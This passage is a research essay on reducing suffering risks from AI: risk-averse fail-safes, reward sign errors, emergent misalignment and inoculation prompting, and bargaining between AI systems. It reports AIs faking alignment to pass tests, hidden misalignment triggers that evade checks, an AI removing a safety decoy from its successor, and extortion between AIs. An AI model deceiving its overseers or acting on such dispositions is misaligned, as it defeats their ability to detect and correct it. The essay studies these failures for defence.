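This utility function has an upper bound but no lower bound, which is a more awkward problem for anyone worried about extreme suffering. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI likes blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. It turns down a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a 1 in 100 million chance of 2,000 red ones. The red paperclips would reduce its utility by about 485 million units (e^(20)), so even at those odds the possible loss outweighs the largest possible gain, which is 1 unit. The AI is therefore fanatical about losses. This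 hardly matters for money, since an AI's wealth won't usually fall far below zero. But Forethought warns that an AI with the same attitude to human welfare might try to drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny risk of something worse. It advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with a goal of maximising welfare, and to aim for AIs that follow instructions within limits.

Gloor's paperclip protector suggests another way the measure could backfire. If a risk-averse AI took over, nearly all of its new resources would be worthless to it, so it would lose nothing by using them to run simulations. If, for illustration, risk aversion halved the chance of a takeover but tripled the expected suffering after one, the overall expected suffering from takeovers would be 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 times as high as without it. Forethought does not discuss this possibility. Gloor does note that an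 AI with modest goals may be easier to compromise with, and Forethought wants AIs to be risk-averse for much the same reason.

Experiments show that developers can teach language models this disposition, though not yet reliably. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small model on gambles with low stakes and then offered it hypothetical ones with astronomical stakes. The model chose the safe, cooperative option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after training with the best methods. This is a large improvement across 98 orders of magnitude in stakes, but, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, a safeguard that fails about 30% of the time is a poor defence against a takeover.

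Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried describing a risk-averse character instead of training models on gambles. They wrote statements such as "I am risk-averse", gave them to one copy of a model, and trained another copy to respond the same way without seeing them. On tests that changed the format of the gambles, the best versions of two Qwen models trained this way chose the intended option at least 90% of the time, compared with at most 57% for versions trained on gambles. On two Gemma models, training on gambles did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious on every question designed to check its exact degree of risk aversion.

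Dhoot and colleagues found that, as a side effect, all four models more strongly preferred immediate reward. This could weaken Forethought's suggestion to pay AIs years later for safety research that nobody can evaluate yet. Neither experiment offered a model a real chance to rebel, and nobody could safely run one that did.

### Can anyone shape the goals of a misaligned AI?

Both proposals assume that developers who fail to give an AI the right goals can still make its wrong goals less dangerous. One possible reason is that a rough influence over what the AI wants may be enough for this modest aim, even if it is too rough to align the AI. Similarly, a parent may have no say in a child's choice of career and still bring the child up not to be cruel. The comparison assumes that training has some lasting effect, and Macé and colleagues examine when it would.

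They first consider the case in which an AI's final goals depend strongly on what happens early in training. The AI begins with rough motivations that help it earn reward, such as "harm rivals when they are winning", and at some point these settle into a fairly coherent goal. The AI then understands its situation well enough to see that it should behave well until training is over, and later training no longer changes what it wants. Developers can reduce spite in this case only if they can predict which early motivations a training method will produce and how these will affect the final goal. The work would be wasted if spiteful motivations always disappeared when the goal formed, or if their effect on the final goal were unpredictable.

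If an AI's final goals depend only weakly on early training, they depend mainly on which behaviour training rewards most and which solutions neural networks tend to find. Developers could then reduce spite by changing what they reward, even if the reward is wrong in other ways. This works only if training doesn't favour AIs that merely pretend to share the rewarded goal, and if the goal carries over to new situations as intended. An AI that pretends would pass tests for spite whether or not it was spiteful.

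Experiments on other values give mixed evidence about whether early training lasts. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), a model trained midway to have compassion for animals scored 60.2% on a test of that value. After further training to be helpful, its score fell to 35.7%. After further training on programming instead, it scored 65.2%, not a significant change. So whether an early disposition survives can depend on the kind of later training, and developers would have to test for it again after every stage. These scores measure what a model writes, though, and a misaligned AI might write compassionate answers without being compassionate.

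*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) looks at an even earlier stage, training models from scratch on different material about AI systems. The worry is that a model whose training material about AIs mostly shows them misbehaving may be more likely to misbehave as an AI assistant. If this material has that effect, developers could influence an AI's dispositions before it is capable of deceiving them.

Forethought relies on a similar head start, since risk aversion might take hold before an AI has long-term goals or understands how training works. In an experiment that it cites, 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. Training also doesn't have to give the AI exactly the right goals, because a risk-averse AI could want paperclips or almost anything else and still be safe enough to bargain with. Forethought uses real money and computing power as payment because these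 are useful for almost any goal. An AI that seems risk-averse about a made-up score might still gamble for paperclips, whereas one that is truly risk-averse about resources probably has the same attitude to what it can make with them. But Forethought concedes that an AI already hiding a desire for vast resources would fake risk aversion too.

The optimistic case therefore seems reasonable for an AI that becomes misaligned gradually, through slightly wrong rewards, but weak for one that learns early on to deceive its developers.

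### When the fail-safe fails too

Engineers often combine several imperfect safeguards so that an accident happens only if all of them fail. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit depends on the safeguards failing for different reasons. With ten safeguards that each have a 10% chance of failing, the chance that they all fail is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent. If they always fail together, it is 10%, the same as with one safeguard.

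A fail-safe is needed only when alignment fails, so its reliability in those cases matters more than its overall reliability. Suppose, for illustration, that alignment fails in 10% of cases and the fail-safe also fails in 10%. If the failures are independent, both happen in 1% of cases. But if the fail-safe fails in 80% of the cases in which alignment fails, both happen in 8%. The fail-safe would still work 90% of the time overall, and it would fail only about 2% of the time in tests on well-behaved models, which would make it look excellent. A cruder measure that worked half the time, whether or not alignment had failed, would do better, because both would fail in only 5% of cases.

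Dung and Mai examined which of seven conditions would undermine each of seven alignment techniques. They found that the inexpensive techniques that rely on feedback from people or AI systems share almost all of their weaknesses. These techniques can fail if an AI learns early in its development to pretend to be aligned, or if its training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways. The second condition threatens all but one of the seven techniques.

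Dung and Mai did not assess fail-safe measures, but both of these weaknesses seem to apply to reducing spite and to training AIs to be risk-averse. Each measure depends on a trained disposition lasting in conditions that training never covered, and that disposition is easy to fake. A backup goal has a similar weakness if the deception that hid the AI's real goal also works on the safety check. Training for risk aversion does avoid the common problem that people may struggle to judge an AI's work, such as a long program or a piece of research, because they can calculate exactly which gamble a risk-averse AI should choose.

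Alignment training may already make language models more averse to risk. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest had this effect. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. But if a model is cautious because it is playing a responsible assistant, its caution may disappear when alignment fails, which is when people need it. Separate training for risk aversion might avoid this, and researchers could check by deliberately making a model misaligned and measuring how cautious it still is.

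Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often favour a technique whose failures are unrelated to those of other techniques, even if it is less reliable on its own. This is a reason to look beyond training for fail-safe measures. Limits on what an AI can reach and monitoring by separate systems can also fail, but they don't require the AI to have learned anything.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. A developer is considering whether to spend $2 million on making its AI systems less spiteful, by scoring agents on absolute performance and filtering the human data. Without the measure, its systems have:

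- a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a destructive conflict that does $100 billion of harm;
- a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing mass suffering as bad as a loss of $10 trillion;
- a 1 in a billion chance of causing astronomical suffering as bad as a loss of $10²².

The expected harm is $100 million for the conflict, $100 million for mass suffering and $10 trillion for astronomical suffering. Suppose that spite causes 20% of the harm in each case, and that the new training would halve the spite if its effects lasted in a misaligned AI. If c is the chance that they last, the training prevents a fraction r = 0.2 × 0.5 × c = 0.1c of each expected harm.

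Macé and colleagues' analysis helps estimate c. Two conditions must hold whether goals depend strongly or weakly on early training. Someone who gives each a 55% chance, assuming the other holds, gets a c of about 0.30, while someone who gives each a 14% chance gets about 0.02.

| Chance that the effects last (c) | Benefit from less conflict | Conflict and mass suffering | All three outcomes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
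| 0.30 | $3 million | $6 million | $300 billion |
| 0.15 | $1.5 million | $3 million | $150 billion |
| 0.02 | $0.2 million | $0.4 million | $20 billion |

With the astronomical outcome included, the measure looks worth far more than it costs in every row. Ignoring outcomes with a probability below one in a million removes that outcome. If c is 0.30, the measure is still worth $6 million, three times its cost. Capping the harm also leaves it worth more than it costs, unless the cap is below about $66 billion, so the argument doesn't depend on the astronomical outcome. If c is 0.02, the benefit without that outcome is only a fifth of the cost, and only someone willing to act on a one-in-a-billion outcome should pay for the measure.

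The middle row is less clear. At $2 million, the measure is worth buying only if mass suffering counts. The probability of mass suffering is above the cut-off, but the developer's own chance of preventing it is 0.00001 × 0.015, or about 1 in 7 million. A developer that ignores chances below one in a million would leave out this benefit and reject the measure.

The benefit is proportional to each input, so the verdict depends most on the input people know least about. Here that is c, which differs by a factor of 15 between the top and bottom rows. The measure breaks even at a c of 0.2 if only the conflict counts and at 0.1 if mass suffering counts too. The 20% share for spite is also a guess, and at 2% the measure would not break even in any row without the tail. But experiments could narrow c sooner than the other inputs. Researchers could train two sets of models, one with relative scoring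 and one without, make both misaligned in some unrelated way, and see whether the difference in spite survives.

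## Guarding against inverted objectives

In 2019, a bug at OpenAI produced a small AI that pursued what its designers wanted it to avoid.

### The sign error of 2019

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe the accident in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They were training GPT-2, an early language model, to continue book passages in a positive and happy way. Paid labellers read four possible continuations of a passage and picked the best. A separate network, the reward model, learned from these choices to score any continuation, and the researchers then trained GPT-2 to write continuations that scored highly.

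A high score isn't enough, because some strings of words score well and mean nothing. In a test without any safeguard against this, the model wrote phrases like "flowed instantly easily easily easily". Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from normal text. For a passage x and a continuation y, training maximised

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability the model in training assigns to the continuation, and ρ(y|x) is the probability the original model assigned to it. β sets the strength of the penalty, which grows as the model in training assigns more probability to text that the original model would rarely have written.

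Under this objective, the ideal model gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose β is 1 and the original model was equally likely to write two continuations, which score 2 and −2. The ideal model is then e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to write the higher-scoring one.

When the team reorganised its code, it introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This alone would usually have produced gibberish, since maximising −R rewards low scores but also rewards drifting away from normal text. But the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty too, which cancelled the error in that term. In effect, training maximised

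−r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Training still pushed the model to write normal English, but now it also pushed the model toward the lowest possible score. In the example above, the model would favor the worse continuation by 55 to 1.

Labellers had been told to treat sexually explicit or offensive text as strongly negative. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed only after it had finished. They suggested copying Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that any labeller could halt a training run that had gone wrong.

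The accident did little harm because the model could write only a sentence or so at a time, but it illustrates a general problem. The reward model had learned what people disliked most so that training could steer away from it. The wrong sign made training steer toward it instead, so a more accurate reward model would have made the output worse.

### Yudkowsky's separation principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes keeping an AI's design far from any design that would bring about a fate worse than death. *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, treats two designs as close if a simple mistake turns one into the other. Suppose an AI contains a complete and correct description of human values, V, and maximises it. A single flipped sign would make it maximise −V, so it would seek the worst outcome that human values can identify. An AI that maximises paperclips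 might kill everyone, but flipping its sign would only make it avoid paperclips.

One possible patch is to give the AI the goal U = V + W, where W is a decoy under which the worst possible event is somebody writing a certain meaningless string on paper. If the sign of U flipped, the AI would fill the universe with pieces of paper bearing that string, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. The decoy would also give extortionists something harmless to threaten, much as a surrogate goal would.

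Yudkowsky thinks this patch would fail because a capable AI would remove it. People would only have a reason to write the string because it is terrible under the AI's goal. The AI's easiest way to prevent this could therefore be to leave W out of the goal of any successor it builds, and the successor would then have no decoy. A modified decoy might avoid this by using an event that nobody minds but that would happen occasionally anyway, because the AI would then have a reason to keep caring about it. Designers would have to weight W so that the AI made a small effort to prevent the event without neglecting what people do care about.

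Yudkowsky prefers a more thorough solution for early AI systems, which is never to give them a full description of human values, and especially not the parts that identify outcomes worse than death. Such an AI would carry out limited tasks and avoid all large effects on the world except those its operators had approved. It would therefore avoid terrible effects without containing any description of them. Flipping the sign of its goal would still be dangerous, but the flipped goal wouldn't single out anything worse than death.

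Most simple goals that are bad for people would kill them rather than lead to outcomes worse than death, so designers may be able to stay well away from those worse outcomes altogether. This strategy does not work for ordinary catastrophes, because an AI powerful enough to save the world is always close to one that could destroy it. Developers can only try to prevent the mistakes that lead from one to the other.

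For an AI that learns from human judgements, Yudkowsky suggests that people give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". If, for example, a good outcome scores 100, death −100 and lasting torture −10,000, an AI with the sign of its scores flipped will seek torture. If death and torture both score −100, it has no reason to prefer torture and will probably choose whichever is easier to bring about.

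A reader of the Arbital entry points out an obvious drawback of pooling. An AI that can't tell death from fates worse than death won't prefer either one when it has to choose. It might keep a dying patient in agony alive because it gives no weight to the patient's wish to die. Another reader doubts that an AI can learn what people value without also learning what they dislike, since valuing freedom from pain means comparing it with pain.

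OpenAI's accident supports the second reader's doubt. The labellers only picked the best of four continuations, so they never ranked the bad ones against each other. But the reward model could still learn a scale of badness, because a mildly gloomy continuation would sometimes win and an explicit one almost never would. Pooling would probably require labellers to choose at random whenever every option was bad. Developers can keep the worst outcomes out of the reward, but pooling can't remove what a language model has already learned about them from billions of pages of text, which include many descriptions of torture.

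Yudkowsky's argument for the principle also has a fanatical element, because it treats even very tiny probabilities of such outcomes as worth reducing.

### When narrow training makes a model malicious

More recent experiments show that a model can turn malicious without a sign error. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming, for instance by claiming that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 6,000 examples were enough to cause this. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

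Control experiments suggested that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. Models trained on secure code stayed well behaved, and so did models trained on the same insecure code when the user's request gave a legitimate purpose, such as a security class.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) looks for the cause of emergent misalignment inside GPT-4o. It first shows that the effect isn't specific to code. Training on 6,000 pieces of bad advice about a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance, also produced broad misalignment, and subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than absurd advice.

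Wang and colleagues then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity rose most after the bad training, then strengthened or weakened them to see how the model's answers changed. The most influential feature, which they called the "toxic persona", normally responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o malicious, while weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Their explanation is that a model learns many characters from its original training text. Playing a nasty character makes bad advice more likely, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, including its other bad habits.

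The damage was easy to reverse, at least on the usual tests. Training on 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on a similar amount of good health advice, a different subject, reduced them to 0.5%.

### Is there really an evil persona?

Later experiments partly support this explanation. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four openly available models. Bad training made 17% to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. Strengthening a single feature in one model that had not had this training raised its share of misaligned answers to 62%, while strengthening randomly chosen features had almost no effect. But the form of the training text matters as well as its subject. Training on questions and answers that a language model had written from web documents about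 villains reliably made models malicious, while training on the human-written documents themselves did not.

Nadaf found a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before the model was trained on a narrow bad behaviour. Blocking them throughout that training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking random directions changed nothing. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have prevented the model from learning much from that data at all. This makes the result weaker evidence for a pre-existing persona than it seems. Nadaf also tested only one model.

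Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. For 12 combinations of model and training data, they measured how close each of 822 test questions was to the training data in the original model's internal activity. After training, questions closer to the training data tended to get more evil answers (the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73). Models that were only told to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. Rewriting the same training content in a different format, such as turning medical advice into code, cut the misalignment by 52.5% on average.

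Li and colleagues also found that a correction for one misaligned model can make another more misaligned. A model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own "misalignment direction" lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

Models trained on bad data don't describe themselves consistently. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained six versions of one model, each on a different kind of bad data, and asked each version whether it resembled an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice picked the misaligned description at least 96% of the time, while those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always picked the aligned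 one. Yet the version trained on bad legal advice gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts on 92% of questions.

Models clearly have features that make them more or less malicious, but the idea of a single evil character taking over is too simple. A detector for one such character would miss some dangerous models.

The Center on Long-Term Risk focuses its experimental work on model personas. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* aims to understand how traits such as sadism, spite and punitiveness arise and how to steer models away from them. If an AI is misaligned anyway, the organisation would rather it were indifferent to people than malicious.

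The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* acknowledges that its approach could be wrong. Heavy optimisation might produce certain traits whatever persona a model starts with, and a superintelligent AI might have a character with no human counterpart. The organisation calls its research a bet that the first powerful systems will resemble today's. The bet seems reasonable, since researchers can't experiment on systems that don't exist yet.

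### How this differs from a sign error

A sign error reverses the objective, so training pushes the model towards the worst outcomes for as long as it runs. In emergent misalignment, training works correctly but uses bad examples, and the model generalises from them in an unexpected way. Most answers in Betley and colleagues' tests were still normal, and there is little sign of a consistent goal behind the bad ones.

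A few good examples greatly reduce emergent misalignment, but they can't fix a flipped reward, because training would push the model away from them. More accurate information about what people want would only make the inverted target more precise.

One of OpenAI's experiments falls between the two cases. Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with an automatic grader built to reward wrong answers on code, health, law or car maintenance. The model often became broadly misaligned, and in its written reasoning it sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona. A reward is only a number and carries much less information than a written example, yet it was enough to produce malice that nobody had described. A reversed grader for one narrow subject could therefore do damage well beyond that subject. But the model also became less coherent later in training, so the researchers studied earlier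 versions. An incoherent AI is easier to notice and less able to do harm.

### The guards and their costs

The easiest guard is a sign check, in which engineers feed the code some clearly good and clearly bad outputs before training and confirm that training would favour the good ones. The check has to cover the whole calculation, because the 2019 bug came from a change to the code, and testing the reward model's scores alone might not have caught it. A short trial run on a small model would be more thorough, because engineers could see whether its answers improved. The trial run takes a few hours of work and some computing time.

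Early behavioural tests catch a wider range of mistakes. Developers sample the model's answers during training and stop the run automatically if the answers get worse, or let anyone who sees the answers stop it. They can also monitor the model's internal features. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though behavioural tests still showed no misalignment. These checks take engineers' time and computing power, and false alarms interrupt training.

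These tests can detect only the behavior that their questions elicit. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained poison and all other dishes were safe. When fish dishes made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o showed no misalignment on ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

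Insecure code had a similar effect. GPT-4o models trained on a mixture of insecure code and good conversations gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when the code made up 90% of the data. But when told to format its answers as a Python program, a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time. The retraining that worked so well for OpenAI was also incomplete. After training on 10,000 good conversations, a model that had learned from insecure code still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time in that format, about ten times its rate on standard questions. Tests should therefore include questions that resemble the training data.

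Screening the data doesn't solve the problem either. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained a model on harmless but false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The more strongly the model disbelieved the answers, the more misaligned it became. The share of misaligned answers rose from 4% after training on slightly wrong mathematics solutions to over 60% after training on the most wrong ones. They also changed single facts about current events. Two content filters flagged at most 2.2% of this data, but 76% to 99% of openly harmful advice.

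Pooled labels are easy to adopt if they only require new instructions for labellers. The larger drawback is that the AI can't choose the lesser of two evils, which would matter in medicine and war.

Inoculation prompting guards specifically against emergent misalignment. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every bad training example. The instruction already accounted for the bad behaviour, so training had less effect on the model's general character. Once trained, the models rarely misbehaved without the instruction. The technique takes almost no extra effort, and Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used it in training its production models.

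Inoculation hides some of the bad behaviour without removing it. Tan and colleagues could bring that behaviour back with the instruction "You are evil", and to some extent even with "You write insecure code". Dubiński and colleagues got misaligned answers using harmless instructions such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI".

In another test, they trained models on 90 facts that fit Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. A model trained without inoculation claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time when asked for its name in the format of those 90 examples. Inoculation with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" usually brought this close to zero. But when the prompt included that instruction again, the rate was nearly 100%, and even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often triggered the persona.

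The results are better when a model trains on its own answers, as in most reinforcement learning. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 misbehaved under the original instruction in 11.6% of answers after training on its own, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's. Similar and opposite instructions no longer had any effect. The benefit isn't reliable, though, because one of the other models that Dubiński and colleagues tested did not improve much.

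Researchers have since made the technique leak less. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, give the bad instruction only to the doubtful examples and train on a small set of safe ones under a variety of ordinary instructions. The unwanted trait leaked less than with standard inoculation in all 36 comparisons, and the difference was statistically clear in 33. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) replaces the instruction with a small set of weights that already has the bad trait, which developers attach during training and then discard. This leaves fewer unexpected triggers, but versions that preserve more of the wanted behaviour lose part of that advantage.

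Testers may also be able to predict the remaining triggers. According to *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), the instructions that bring bad behaviour back most strongly are those that put the model in an internal state close to the one the inoculation produced.

None of this would help much with a flipped reward. Inoculation works only if developers know which bad trait to name, and a sign error is a problem because nobody expects it.

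### Would anyone fail to notice?

One argument for dismissing inverted objectives is that developers would notice them long before release. OpenAI's researchers noticed theirs as soon as they looked at the finished model. A model trained from scratch with a flipped reward would probably never become competent. To escape notice, it would also have to learn to hide its behaviour before anyone looked, while training was making that behaviour worse.

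This is convincing for a complete reversal, but less so for a partial one. A modern reward can combine many components, and one might matter only in rare situations, such as when an AI decides how to treat a defeated opponent. If that component's sign flipped, the model could behave well in nearly every test. Models now also start this stage of training with a great deal of knowledge, so a flipped reward is less likely to leave them incompetent. Developers may also change a model again after release, with less testing than it had originally.

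People also notice such errors only if they are looking. In 2019 nobody was looking, and the training ran to the end. The objection is therefore a reason to consider a disaster considerably less likely, but it is a poor reason to skip the checks, since it holds only if developers carry them out.

A sign error could cause an s-risk only if it went unnoticed and the AI also had an accurate idea of what people most want to avoid, enough power to bring it about on a vast scale, and a goal stable enough to keep pursuing it. The 2019 model had only a crude idea of what people most want to avoid, and it had neither the power nor the stable goal. These requirements make an s-risk from a sign error very improbable, even though the bug itself is quite ordinary.

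### A worked example

Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer planning to train a major AI system is considering two safeguards. Sign checks and early tests would cost $100,000 and prevent 80% of the expected harm from inverted rewards. A redesign that keeps outcomes worse than death out of the system's goals would cost $50 million, mostly because the system would be less useful. It would remove 90% of the expected harm from the two most extreme outcomes, but it would not prevent any inversions.

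| Outcome of an inverted reward | Probability | Harm | Benefit of the checks | Benefit of the redesign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The developer has to repeat a training run | 1 in 100 | $20 million | $160,000 | 0 |
| The released system harms its users | 1 in 1,000 | $1 billion | $800,000 | 0 |
| Mass suffering | 1 in 10 million | $10 trillion | $800,000 | $900,000 |
| Astronomical suffering | 1 in a trillion | $10²² | $8 billion | $9 billion |

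With every outcome included, both guards appear to be worth far more than they cost. A probability cut-off of one in a million removes the last two rows, but the checks are still worth $960,000, almost ten times their cost. Avoiding the wasted training run would alone justify them. They remain worthwhile under any harm cap above about $11 million. The developer's own chance of preventing harm to users is 1 in 1,250, far above the cut-off.

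The redesign is worth nothing without those rows. If they are restored but the harm is capped at $10 trillion, the redesign is still not justified, because the benefit in the astronomical row falls from $9 billion to $9 and the total is only about $900,000. The case for the redesign is therefore tail-dependent.

A developer could still justify the redesign by showing that mass suffering is more likely than the table assumes. The redesign breaks even at a probability of about 1 in 180,000, or about 1 in 36,000 if the developer already runs the checks, which leave only a fifth of the harm for it to reduce. Both probabilities are above the cut-off, so someone with good evidence for them could support the redesign without fanaticism. A much cheaper form of separation, such as pooling labels only where the AI will never have to choose between two terrible outcomes, would need less evidence. If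 it cost $500,000 and had the same effect, it would break even at about 1 in 3.6 million with the checks in place. That is below the cut-off, so the developer would only have to show that the probability of mass suffering reaches the cut-off.

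## Reducing destructive conflict between AI systems

An AI system with a flipped sign can do enormous damage, but so can two systems that work exactly as their designers intended, if they fight each other.

### Why capable agents might still fight

Suppose two AIs are dividing 100 units of some resource, and a fight would destroy most of it and leave each with 10. Any split that gives both more than 10 units is better for both than fighting. But even capable agents might still fight, because there are many such splits and each AI prefers the ones that give it more.

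Two AIs can end up in conflict because each is uncertain about what the other will do. Suppose each can either insist on 60 units or settle for 40. An AI that insists gets 60 if the other settles and 10 if it doesn't, so it does better to insist whenever it thinks the other is more than 60% likely to settle. Both AIs can believe this at the same time, in which case both insist and get only 10 each. More intelligence doesn't necessarily help, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength and resolve, and more intelligent AIs are also better at bluffing.

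AIs may also be able to bind themselves in ways that people can't, such as by building a successor that is incapable of accepting less than 60. An AI that does this first, and proves it, leaves its opponent to choose between accepting 40 units and fighting, which would leave it with 10, so both AIs have a reason to commit first. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, points out that verifying a commitment may take time, so both could lock in a demand for 60 before either learns what the other has done. Their demands would then total 120 units, and the resulting fight would leave each with 10.

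An AI could promise to drop its demand if the other side turned out to have made an incompatible one. But it might prefer a commitment without this exception, reasoning that an opponent that knew about the exception would demand as much as it liked. Spite would make these problems worse, since a spiteful AI counts its opponent's losses as a gain.

### Keeping the demands, avoiding the damage

The AIs could avoid the fight by agreeing on a fair split, but they may have different ideas of fairness. An easier solution is to keep their demands and change what happens when those demands conflict. Suppose the two AIs agree beforehand that, if bargaining fails, they will simulate the war and honour the result. Each has an even chance of winning the simulation. The winner takes 90 units and the loser gets 10, the same as the loser would have had after a real war. All 100 units survive, and each AI's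 expected share rises from 10 units to 50, even though both still demand 60.

This is an example of a safe Pareto improvement, an idea that Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds whatever the parties' original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer considered people who leave the bargaining to representatives and can't assign probabilities to what the representatives will do. These people can still look for new instructions that are certain to produce a result at least as good for everyone as the old instructions would.

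DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give a more general definition. Let **p** be the list of strategies that the parties would use, and let Uᵢ(**p**) be what party i gets as a result. A change f to those strategies is a safe Pareto improvement if

Uᵢ(f(**p**)) ≥ Uᵢ(**p**)

for every party i and every possible **p**, and if at least one party does strictly better in at least one case.

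The improvement can be partial. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor. One insists on a 50% share, while the other insists on 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. They could keep these demands but agree that, if talks fail, each will try to take over without using doomsday devices. The outcome would still be terrible, but less so than if a device were set off.

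Single combat between champions is a historical precedent for settling a war this way, but it also shows the main weakness, which is that the losing side still has its army and may refuse to accept the result. A simulated war therefore needs commitments that the loser can't break. It also needs a simulation that both sides trust, which may be hard to find if they are fighting because they disagree about who would win. A very detailed simulation might also contain minds that can suffer. A lottery would avoid that problem, but the two sides would have to agree on the odds.

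### How a surrogate goal works

Simulated conflict deals with clashing demands, while surrogate goals deal with threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016 and Baumann coined the name in 2017. Yudkowsky's decoy term is an independent version of the idea. It works as follows:

1. An AI wants to prevent suffering, so an extortionist could threaten to torture people unless the AI hands over some resource.
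2. Before any bargaining starts, the designers also make the AI dislike something harmless, such as the manufacture of steel cubes exactly 37 millimetres wide.
3. The AI responds to a threat to make cubes just as it would to an equally credible threat to torture people. If it would give in to the torture threat 30% of the time, it gives in to the cube threat 30% of the time.
4. Making the cubes costs the extortionist slightly less than carrying out the torture, perhaps 4 units instead of 5. Both threats are equally likely to work, so the extortionist threatens to make cubes.
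5. If the AI refuses and the extortionist carries out the threat, the result is a pile of steel cubes.

Whenever a threat fails, the extortionist saves a unit and nobody suffers. The AI is no easier to exploit than before, because it gives in no more often.

The extortionist has to believe that the AI really cares about the cubes. If the AI only pretended to care, it would refuse every demand backed by a threat to the cubes, and extortionists would go back to threatening people. Designers can make up for the extortionist's doubt by having the AI treat a threat against the cubes like a threat against people that would take far more resources to carry out, so that the extortionist saves more by targeting the cubes. DiGiovanni notes that the AI doesn't strictly need a new goal, as long as it can credibly commit to treating both kinds of threat alike.

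A surrogate goal protects only against harm that somebody threatens in order to get something. It would not stop an AI from destroying a city that is in its way.

### When would each side agree?

A safe Pareto improvement makes everyone better off if all parties adopt it and otherwise bargain as before. But an AI deciding whether to join has to consider how the others will react, and DiGiovanni identifies three risks.

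The other participants may bargain harder under the agreement, because they lose less if bargaining fails. Suppose the first AI in the earlier example has locked in its demand for 60 and the second has not committed to anything. Without the agreement, the second AI would settle for 40, since fighting would leave it with 10. With the agreement, it can refuse and expect 50 from the simulated war. The first AI then also expects 50, which is 10 less than if it had never signed. The first AI can protect itself by joining only if the second makes the same demands it would have made had the first stayed out. DiGiovanni calls this condition participation independence.

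AIs that stay out of the agreement may also bargain harder. An outsider might raise its demand from 60 to 80 because it takes the first AI's willingness to sign as evidence of reluctance to fight. A promise between the participants doesn't prevent this.

Finally, the participants may prefer different improvements. One AI might propose simulating a war in space, where it is strong, while the other proposes simulating a cyberwar. They would then have replaced one bargaining problem with another.

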